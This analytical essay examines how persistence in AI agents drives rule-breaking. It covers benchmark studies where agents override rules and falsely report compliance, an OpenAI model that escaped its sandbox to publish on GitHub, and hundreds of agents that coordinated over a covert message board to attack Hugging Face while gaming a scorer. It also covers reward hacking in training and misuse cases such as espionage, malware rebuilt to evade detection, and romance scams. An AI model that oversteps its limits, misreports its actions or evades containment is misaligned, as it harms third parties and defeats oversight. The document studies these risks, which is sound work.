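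In some of the 178 violations in the sample, the agent did not decide to override a rule. In 37, it ran a command as a test or by mistake, and in others it confused the protected item with something else. In a fifth of the violations, it assumed that the tool would block anything forbidden. A person might make the same assumption about office software, and an organisation could make it true by having the tools enforce the rules.

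The final reports were often misleading. In 60 of the 178 cases, the agent claimed to have followed the rule. In another 49 it described what it had done without calling it a violation, and in two it left the action out. It disclosed the violation in only 67 cases, and tried to justify it in 43 of those. One agent published a status update without the required approval, sending an email notification to 6,412 people, and then reported that the update was still a draft.

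Models that broke rules more often also tended to disclose it less often. The six models with the highest violation rates each disclosed their violations in only one to nine of 19 or 20 sampled cases, while each of the other six did so in most of its cases. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own reports will therefore miss the most violations from the models that break rules most often.

### More chances or greater willingness

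The timing of the violations gives a partial test of the stop-or-violate model. Each persistent run had a matching run of the same AI model on the same task without persistence. In 439 pairs, only the persistent agent broke the rule. In half of these, it did so before any re-prompt, when the two runs differed only in their opening instructions. So re-prompts account for at most half of the added violations.

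Some of these early violations might have occurred by chance, since each run happened only once. The totals imply that in 83 other pairs, the agent broke the rule only without persistence. If about 83 of the 439 were also due to chance, and all of them came before a re-prompt, 136 of the remaining 356 violations would still have come before one. The opening instructions therefore seem to have had an effect separate from that of the re-prompts.

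The instruction to finish could still have had that effect only by making agents try more times before they first stopped, which would give them more chances to break the rule. That would lower s and leave q unchanged. But the agents' reasoning suggests that the instruction also changed what they were willing to do. In 42% of the sampled violations, the agent cited the instruction to see the job through as a reason for overriding the rule, and in 37% it cited the re-prompt. It mistook the re-prompt for the user's permission in only four of 91 cases. An agent's stated reasons may not be the cause of its behaviour, but these fit the early violations better than extra chances alone do.

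The model also overestimates the effect of extra chances. Suppose each re-prompt gave the agent another stint of work, up to seven stints in total, and each stint had the same chance of a violation as a whole run without persistence. The violation rates, calculated separately for each AI model and then averaged, would be about 60% for document rules and 24% for user-stated ones. The actual rates were 43.6% and 8.5%. An agent that has stopped once because of a rule will probably stop for the same reason again, much as agents that fail a problem once tend to fail it again.

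In another set of runs, each time the agent stopped, the harness replied with only the notice that the message didn't come from the user, without telling the agent to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations did not differ significantly from those in runs without persistence. But the agents did little work in the extra turns. The median run had seven more model calls than a run without persistence and only two more tool calls. So an extra turn does little harm when the agent isn't told to use it, but this doesn't show that more attempts at the task would be harmless.

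Persistence raised violations by 22.3 percentage points when the agent could break a document rule by skipping an approval or review, but by only 3.3 points (not significant) when breaking the rule meant sharing protected data. The data-sharing tools have no emergency option, so perhaps nothing stopped the agent from sending the data at the first attempt, in which case persistence could add little.

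Research on models' internal activity also suggests that q can change during a run. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used everyday stories to identify a pattern of internal activity associated with a task going badly. In three open models, this pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated, and on impossible or difficult programming tasks it grew stronger in the turns before a model cheated. Moderately weakening the pattern made the Qwen model they tested cheat less, so it seems to affect behaviour in that model. Weakening it further made the agent read failed tests as passed. In gpt-oss-20b, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so there it might only reflect that the task was going badly.

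Anthropic identified internal patterns linked to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters who felt those emotions. According to the trade publication CMOtech, the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger after repeated failures on impossible programming tasks, and artificially strengthening it led to more cheating. The pattern can have this effect whether or not the model feels anything.

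How long the agent continues matters even more if q rises with failure. Suppose q starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each failure. An agent with a 50% chance of stopping after each failure has a 5.4% chance of eventually breaking a rule, only slightly above the 3.8% when q stays at 2%. If the agent has only a 5% chance of stopping after each failure, its chance of breaking a rule rises from 28.6% to 59%.

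Behavioural evidence that q rises is weaker. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average cheating rate rose only from 33% to 38%, and this could be because agents had more chances to cheat or because they became more willing to. They also found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the cheating. Jiang and Tang (2026) found in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that longer tasks and unreliable tools each made agents less likely to meet explicit requirements. But an agent can also fail to meet a requirement because it has lost track of it.

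### Is weak rule-following to blame?

The results for GLM 5.3 suggest that the main fault may be weak rule-following rather than persistence. With persistence, it made more than twice as many tool calls, but the number of runs in which it broke a document rule rose only from one to two out of 194. It took the same action in 94.3% of runs where no rule forbade it, so a general tendency not to act doesn't explain the low number of violations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also worked for longer with persistence, and its violations of document rules fell from six runs to three, a difference that could easily be chance. The stop-or-violate model predicts very few violations when q is close to zero, unless s is also close to zero.

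*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for this view. The researchers gave five models simulated office and technical jobs, some of them urgent. Urgency raised the overall rate of unauthorised actions only from 14.5% to 17.7%. Losing the rules had a much larger effect. In ten kinds of urgent job, agents took an unauthorised action in 62% of 250 runs when a summary of their history left out the rules, and in none of 250 when the rules stayed in view. Agents also committed no violations when the summary kept the rules, so summarising did no harm by itself.

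However, every job in that experiment had a permitted way to finish, so an agent that remembered the rule could be both persistent and compliant. In *Unfinished-Bench*, an agent has to choose between persisting and complying, and agents broke rules they had just written down. Urgency is also different from persistence, since an agent with a tight deadline may still stop at the first refusal.

A low violation rate without persistence does not guarantee a low one with it. With persistence, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 11 violations of document rules to 28, and Qwen 3.8 27B went from four to 13. In a test without persistence, both would look almost as safe as GLM 5.3. Weak rule-following and persistence both cause violations, and their effects multiply. Differences between models are much larger than the effect of persistence, so choosing a model that follows rules well probably reduces violations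 more than making a model less persistent.

Where an operator can't change the model, stating the rule in the instructions may help more than turning persistence off. With persistence on, the violation rate was 43.6% when the rule was in a document and 8.5% when the user stated it. Turning persistence off while leaving the rule in the document reduced the rate only to 32.2%. Persistence is also useful. Lee and colleagues found that it raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% on a set of difficult optimisation problems. However, users can state only the rules they know about, and an organisation may have hundreds of documents.

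### What the figures leave open

*Unfinished-Bench* has no human baseline, so it can't show whether agents are more dangerous than the employees who would otherwise do these jobs. An employee might also break a rule to please a manager, but in a real office they could call the person whose signature was missing.

The tasks were also designed so that stopping was the only way to comply. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) used the same design for security work in *ScopeBench* and consider their violation rates an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted solution. If one office assignment in a hundred could not be finished without breaking a rule, the 11.4-point rise for document rules would mean about one extra violation per 900 assignments, or about one a day at a company that gives agents a thousand jobs a day.

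*Unfinished-Bench* tested no proprietary models and used only one harness, but there is some evidence that proprietary models have the same problem. Across eight models, including four proprietary ones, Caldwell and colleagues found that between 34.4% and 86.7% of runs stayed within the rules, and that more capable models weren't consistently better. Lee and colleagues tested the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna in a smaller experiment that also varied how closely a user questioned the agent. Working alone, the model broke no rules in 48 runs without their persistence prompts, but broke a rule in 13 of 48 runs with them. Eleven of those 13 violations came from a single task, so the result shows that a model that follows the rules without persistence prompts can still break them with the prompts, but it's a poor estimate of how often this happens.

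Lee and colleagues used prompts to make agents persistent in their experiments, and they don't claim that this is equivalent to training persistence into a model. A prompt gives the agent an explicit instruction to weigh against a rule, while training may make it just as reluctant to stop without such an instruction. Training could also teach a model to respect rules while it persists, or reward it for breaking them if the developer's scoring doesn't detect violations. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, partly because some of their tasks were impossible, became persistent through training.

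## Two OpenAI cases from 2026

In 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which models trained to be persistent escaped the environments meant to contain them, once to publish a result and once to attack another company. Neither case was an experiment, so nobody varied the agents' persistence while keeping everything else the same. But the agents were working on real systems, and in the second case some worked for days.

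### An hour to publish a result

OpenAI was testing its long-running internal model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, under which participants submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its work.

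Earlier models had given up on publishing, which OpenAI attributes to their being less persistent. Giving up suggests that they had presumably also meant to publish, despite the same instruction. If so, the new model was no more willing to disobey than they were, and they stayed within bounds because they stopped. But OpenAI also mentions that the earlier models failed to find a weakness. They may have lacked the skill, and might have failed even with a full hour. OpenAI doesn't report making an older model continue for that long, or stopping the new one after ten minutes, so the effects of persistence and skill can't be separated in this case.

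The model could have finished its assignment by posting to Slack. It faced an obstacle only because it had adopted a requirement that OpenAI had overruled, whereas the agent in *Unfinished-Bench* had to choose between finishing the task and following the rule. Persistence is riskier in an agent that picks up goals from whatever it reads, because any of those goals may be impossible to reach by permitted means.

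The model may also have forgotten the instruction about Slack, since OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well on long runs. Training this model to remember them better kept it within bounds for longer. If forgetting was the cause, the length of the run mattered more than any tendency to keep going. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model still remembered the instruction when it published.

Forgetting can't explain another incident with the same model. While working on a problem, it found that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and it tried to get them. A security check blocked its first attempt. The model treated the check as another obstacle and worked around it, stating openly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so.

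OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. OpenAI paused use of the model and later restored limited access with new safeguards, including a monitor that follows whole runs. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

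### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its staff found evidence linking its agents to a much more serious incident, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on a closed environment to contain the models. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended them to work isolated from the internet and from one another.

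*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. On 8 July one agent discovered that it could leave text where other agents would find it. Seven hours later, having concluded that its task was impossible, it left a message there asking for help. Other agents answered, and the place became a message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

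The agents did not need to attack anyone. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. A less persistent agent might have submitted the flag anyway and stopped, which would still have been cheating but would not have affected Hugging Face.

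Few of the agents seem to have given up on the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main organisers, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, and some decided to wait for their access to return. One assumed the server was overloaded.

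### The evidence on persistence

OpenAI concluded that persistence contributed to the attack. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and OpenAI found that they often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on.

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and the agents may have had no permitted way to finish them. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up there. An agent that solves its task ends its run, while an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for help, and time to find it, for as long as it keeps working.

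Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, so either the estimate is too high or models sometimes obtained the right flag by another route. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may also be difficult rather than impossible.

Being given an impossible task did not lead most agents to use the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had one of the 198 impossible tasks. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board were from that group, about three-quarters of the group never used it. Some of those agents ran on other models, and many may have had small budgets or finished before the board existed.

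OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when they were given more reasoning effort, meaning a larger allowance of tokens for thinking. This is better evidence for a causal effect than the link with unsolved tasks, because OpenAI, not the agents, set the allowance. It would be close to an experiment if the tasks and models were similar at each level.

Even so, the agents may not have become more willing to break rules as they worked. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the board, even if its behaviour never changes. The operator faces the extra risk either way. But if those extra chances fully explain it, two agents that each run for fifty hours are together about as risky as one that runs for a hundred, and shorter runs reduce the risk only if the operator doesn't run more of them.

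As a third piece of evidence, Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The two models are comparable in scale, so scale doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI doesn't say whether the research model was the one that published on GitHub.

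These shares don't give an attack rate for each model, because neither report says how many agents OpenAI launched on each. If 95% of all the agents ran on the research model, it would be expected to account for 95% of the attackers. The transcripts allow a rough comparison among agents that interacted with the board, since a search found 1,074 of them on the research model and 122 on Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then about 29% of these Sol agents joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the research model agents. That fits the idea that the persistent model was more dangerous, but the Sol agents may also have had smaller budgets or run at different times.

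### Cheating that training rewarded

OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence, among other things, and the model had also learned to cheat. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

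Training had also included tasks that agents couldn't do as intended, usually because a tool was missing or broken. One agent had to set the time of a post on a practice website, but the site had no way to do this. After a broad search, the agent took more control of the system than OpenAI had given it, changed the time and earned a reward. Agents probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often over part of one training run.

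In the stop-or-violate model, such rewards raise q, the chance of breaking a rule after each failure, whereas persistence lowers s, the chance of stopping. Either change, or both, could have led to the attack. The two are hard to separate because a single reward can cause both. If an agent searches for hours, breaks a rule and then succeeds, the reward reinforces both the long search and the rule-breaking.

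The two changes don't have to go together. On *Unfinished-Bench*, GLM 5.3 worked for much longer when prompted to persist and still broke almost no rules. OpenAI could test the explanation by training two versions of a model to be equally persistent and penalising cheating in only one of them, but it reports no such comparison. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover what in training caused the behaviour.

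### What the message board added

Persistence might explain how a few agents found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, but hundreds of agents joined the attack because others told them about it. One agent discovered the method early on 11 July, and another confirmed it and shared it. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Agents that arrived during the attack joined soon after arriving, without first failing for hours.

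Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents fool the scorer. One agent still had a very large budget when others talked it into ending its run early for this purpose, which an agent that stubbornly pursued its own goal would have refused to do.

The group could be persistent even when its individual agents weren't. The agent that started the board had a limited budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer then directed hundreds of agents, and for a time sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A budget stops one run, but it does little to limit the total effort if the next agent can continue where the last one stopped.

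OpenAI had also trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents had learned to leave each other messages by unofficial means, and OpenAI believes this habit grew out of the training with the official tool. Some of the research model's training had taken place while an earlier message board was in use. The model's large share of the attack may therefore reflect what it had learned about collaborating as much as its persistence.

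Still, communication and persistence partly overlap as explanations. The first agents found each other while searching for a way to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. If they had stopped when they ran out of permitted methods, there would probably have been no board for the others to join.

### Missing safeguards and the production prompt

Better containment could have prevented the attack, however persistent the agents were. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, who considered the testing normal but thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared neither well sandboxed nor well monitored.

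OpenAI had also missed a warning. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an improvised message board, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

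Weak containment explains how the agents got so far, but OpenAI's later experiments are more relevant to why they tried. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran in the harness that OpenAI's customers use, with a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) that encourages it to stay within bounds.

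This is the best evidence that persistence alone didn't cause the attack. If the same model behaves a hundred times better on the same tasks with different instructions and software, an operator can prevent most of the harm without retraining it. But OpenAI doesn't say how long the agents worked in each condition. They may have tried just as hard and respected the limits, or they may have stopped sooner, in which case the prompt worked partly by making them less persistent.

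The figure is also preliminary and comes from the company whose products it favours, and it describes how far the rate can fall rather than how far it usually does. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. It had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, so the result may come from a different one. A hundredfold reduction also doesn't remove the risk when an operator runs so many agents. If it had applied equally to all 1,200 agents on the board, about 12 would have remained, and it took only one to find the first way into Hugging Face.

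### Had the agents "gone rogue"?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had done what OpenAI asked. "It's not gone rogue," he said. He thought it had found a way to cheat at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. He pointed out that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

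The later evidence supports Woodward's view of the agents' aims. They were trying to pass their tests, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people rather than automated checks. But the evidence contradicts the claim that they did as OpenAI asked. Their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents also recognised that the attack was out of scope. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

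A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to a dataset. Misgivings like these rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent told a human about the attack. An agent can therefore be dangerous without a hostile goal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" when giving her own opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

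### Who investigated, and on what terms

The GitHub case rests entirely on OpenAI's account. It shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is, because OpenAI doesn't say how often the same model met a restriction and stopped.

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited the three independent investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed with them on the seven questions they would answer, and could remove confidential details from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their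 conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also acknowledge that they took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their findings.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also faked some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, although the only faked results the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. The research model was unavailable, so the investigators couldn't run it again to see what it would do.

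For studying persistence, the choice of transcripts is a bigger problem. The investigators concentrated on agents that had used the board, so they couldn't compare them with the thousands that never did. That comparison would show whether the agents on the board had worked for longer, failed more often or just happened to be running at the right time. OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks and reasoning effort also cover agents that didn't use the board, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

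Neither case had a human control group. Nobody asked engineers to post a result only to Slack while the benchmark's rules told them to publish it, or gave security professionals several days on ExploitGym's impossible tasks. A professional might have concluded just as quickly that a task was broken, but would probably have complained to the organisers, and would have risked prosecution by breaking into another company. People in a large group can also persuade one another to ignore a rule. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how much more often persistent agents overstep than people doing the same work would.

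## What persistence adds to deliberate misuse

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, but a criminal or spy who does want an attack will restart any agent that gives up. How much more he can do with a persistent agent depends on what was limiting him before.

Some harmful projects are limited mainly by patience and labour. A fraudster who befriends people online has to write warm messages for weeks, mostly to people who will never pay. Someone hunting for flaws in a large program has to read code that nobody else thought worth reading. Other projects stall because the attacker lacks skill or resources, such as an equipped laboratory, or because each failure may alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. Many projects have several of these limits, and removing one leaves the others in place.

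### Cheap retries

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack makes the broadest claim for a large effect. OpenAI argues that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that attackers are limited by how much individual people can attend to and coordinate. Agents can carry on from one task to the next, build on each other's discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor separately. OpenAI also expects criminals to build such groups of agents deliberately. That prediction is based on one incident, which was driven mostly by a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

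*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, an essay from the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues more narrowly that an agent's advantage is that it can cheaply keep trying well-known methods long after a human attacker would have used up his budget and moved on. The title refers to a video game cheat that lets players walk through walls, and TrustedSec doesn't think AI gives attackers anything like it. Persistence works because most organisations' defences are a mix of overlapping products, forgotten exceptions and half-finished upgrades built up over years, rather than one consistent barrier, and an agent can test them until it finds a gap. Organisations that were safe only because attackers got frustrated lose that protection.

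The Hugging Face attack fits this account. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports Hugging Face's view that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. The company thought the agents differed from a human attacker in how many paths they could test and how quickly they could replace a failed one. In AISI's simulated attacks, most agents got further with a larger token budget, which also suggests that extra effort helps.

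TrustedSec's main example is a search of WordPress, which has about half a billion installations and whose code people had been examining for more than twenty years. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, gave four agents a clean copy of the source code and told them not to stop when their first efforts failed. The agents found a way for an anonymous visitor to take control of a standard installation. WordPress released fixes and forced automatic updates. TrustedSec suggests that people had concentrated on the parts of the code where they expected to find flaws. It also warns that another run of the same model on the same code might find nothing, so one success doesn't show how often such searches work.

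Persistence helps little against a control that applies everywhere. If every login requires a physical security key, an agent with only a stolen password will fail however many times it tries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking group that wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. The group obtained one AI vendor's credentials, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways of reaching the model, but all of them failed.

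### Success before detection

Even where an attempt could succeed, an attacker may not get as many attempts as he is willing to make. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the defender detects each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. (In the earlier model of rule-breaking, s was the chance of stopping; here it is the chance of success.) The attacker can try again only after a failure that nobody notices, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − d). His chance of succeeding before detection is therefore

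s + (1 − s)(1 − d)s + (1 − s)²(1 − d)²s + … = s/(s + d − sd).

If s is 0.1% and d is 1%, an attacker who never gives up has only a 9.1% chance of succeeding. In the earlier example without detection, an attacker with the same odds per attempt had a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000 attempts. With detection, the attacker succeeds or is caught after 91 attempts on average, so being prepared to make a million attempts gives practically no advantage over being prepared to make a thousand.

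The table shows how the value of patience changes with s and d. The figures are illustrative because nobody has published measured values for real attacks of these kinds.

| Kind of work | s | d | Success within 30 attempts | Within 300 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy attack | 0.1% | 1% | 2.6% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Quieter attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 22.6% | 50.0% |
| Offline search | 0.1% | 0 | 3.0% | 25.9% | 100% |
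| Attack with a method perfected offline | 50% | 1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

An attacker who gives up after 30 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has about a 3% chance overall, whether the defender catches 1% of failed attempts or none. An attacker who never gives up is certain to succeed eventually if no failures are caught, but has only about a 9% chance if 1% are. Detecting failed attempts therefore becomes more valuable as attackers become more persistent. To hold the attacker who never gives up to a 1% chance of success, the defender would have to catch about one failure in ten.

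Here, d counts only detections that end the attack, so an alert that nobody acts on doesn't count. In the Hugging Face attack, "most" of the 17,600 actions failed, which means at least 8,800 failures. If each failure had carried a 1% chance of ending the attack, it would have lasted about 100 failures. The effective chance must have been far lower, partly because Hugging Face couldn't see much of the activity. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents first worked their way through other organisations' systems. There were also hundreds of agents, so shutting out one would not have stopped the rest.

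In practice, s and d also change during an attack. An agent that learns from its errors raises s, while one that sends many requests quickly may raise d. An attacker could lower d by leaving long gaps between attempts, and a tireless agent can wait more easily than a person. But the attacker then loses the advantage of speed, and the defender has more time to fix the weakness.

An attacker who searches a copy of a program on his own computer can fail as often as he likes without alerting the program's owner. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had agents search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several new flaws in one security product. One of its workflows also flagged more than a dozen "possible" flaws in a month, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of those were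 real.

By preparing patiently offline, an attacker can then raise s in the attack itself. In the last row of the table, he arrives with a method that works half the time, so he needs only a couple of attempts and detection has little chance to stop him. Detection software can also help him prepare. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they didn't. In Anthropic's view, this shifts the burden of each new detection back onto defenders, who used to be able to slow an attacker down by publishing one. But Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory", and hidden malware still has to reach its target and get past any other controls there.

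An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. With a 9.1% chance of success against each of 30 targets, he would succeed against at least one 94% of the time, and against 2.7 on average, provided that each target's defenders act separately and no target is immune. This helps a criminal who will take money from anyone more than a spy who needs one particular ministry's files.

Attacking many targets is less of an advantage if one detection can end all the attacks. The company that supplies the model may see the attacker's requests for every target, and one ban stops them all. An attacker can avoid this by running an open model on his own computers, or make detection harder by using stolen access. One activist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month entirely on other customers' stolen keys, which hid his traffic among theirs.

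### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

The best-documented deliberate misuse of persistent agents is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the rest.

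People chose the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to get further into it, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

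At those ratios, one operator could keep roughly 18 to 30 such tasks going at once. But Anthropic estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the effort, which implies that they did much more than approve requests. Some of that effort may have gone into checking the model's work. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to verify every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Even if an agent produces false leads at the same rate as a person, it produces far more of them per day because it doesn't tire, so people have more to check.

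The model's share of the work is also an uncertain measure of its contribution to the result. Anthropic inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. A model that makes thousands of routine requests can account for most of the activity while a person makes the few decisions that matter. There is no comparison with what the group would have achieved without Claude. A state intelligence service can already work around the clock, so Claude may mainly have saved it money.

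Persistence helped the attackers but also made them easier to detect. The agents kept records that let the operators resume a campaign days later without reconstructing what had happened, and they worked on several targets in parallel. At its peak, the system made several requests a second, which no person could do. But Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. It then banned the accounts as it found them, over ten days. The group had escaped notice for a time by convincing Claude that the work was legitimate security testing, so the chance of detection was low at first and rose as the campaign continued.

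This account comes from Anthropic, which makes the model and could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it catches misuse, though it was also unflattering to report that its own product had helped a foreign government break into companies.

The larger effect may be on attackers who could never have hired a team. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same way of working among criminals and individual activists as well as state services. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the ability to organise agents, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. CyberScoop summarised the September report similarly in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. But Anthropic selected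 the cases in that report as the most notable it had found and says they aren't typical misuse, so they show what a small group can do with agents, not how often small groups manage it.

### A week of friendly messages

Persistence should help fraud that depends on long conversations even more than it helps hacking, because such fraud requires no technical breakthrough. In a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks or months winning a stranger's trust before steering the victim to a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people, most of them trafficking survivors, who had worked in the Southeast Asian compounds that run such scams. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% made first contact with victims or built up their trust, mostly by following scripts. Senior specialists then took over to get the money.

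The researchers then compared how well an agent and people could build trust. They told 22 volunteers to chat by text with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. They did not tell the volunteers that one partner was an agent. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o summarising the conversations. The human partners had six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

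The volunteers trusted the agent more than their human partners (p = 0.007), and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partners. They sent the agent 70–80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Instant replies at all hours don't explain its advantage, because it paused for minutes before answering and went offline at night. It followed up after long silences when a second model judged that the volunteer was open to more conversation.

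This is the closest thing to a direct test of patience, but it doesn't isolate it. The agent may have done better because it stayed engaged throughout, or because it wrote more warmly. The human partners were university recruits who chatted as part of their job and had none of a real scammer's experience. The requests also differed, since the agent recommended a productivity app and the people recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext.

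The sample was also small: of 22 volunteers, 46% is ten people and 18% is four. A standard paired test would give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people agreed to both requests. To isolate the effect of patience, researchers could have the human partners work in shifts so that whoever answered was rested, and have the human and agent partners make the same request and send messages equally often. If the agent still did better, its advantage would come from what it wrote.

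Detection does little to limit these scams. When a target stops answering, the scammer has usually lost only time. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used content filters on 250 generated romance-scam dialogues, and none correctly identified any of them. The filters flagged a few dialogues, but only because they misread innocent remarks. Each message is friendly and harmless, so the scam is recognizable only from the direction of the whole conversation.

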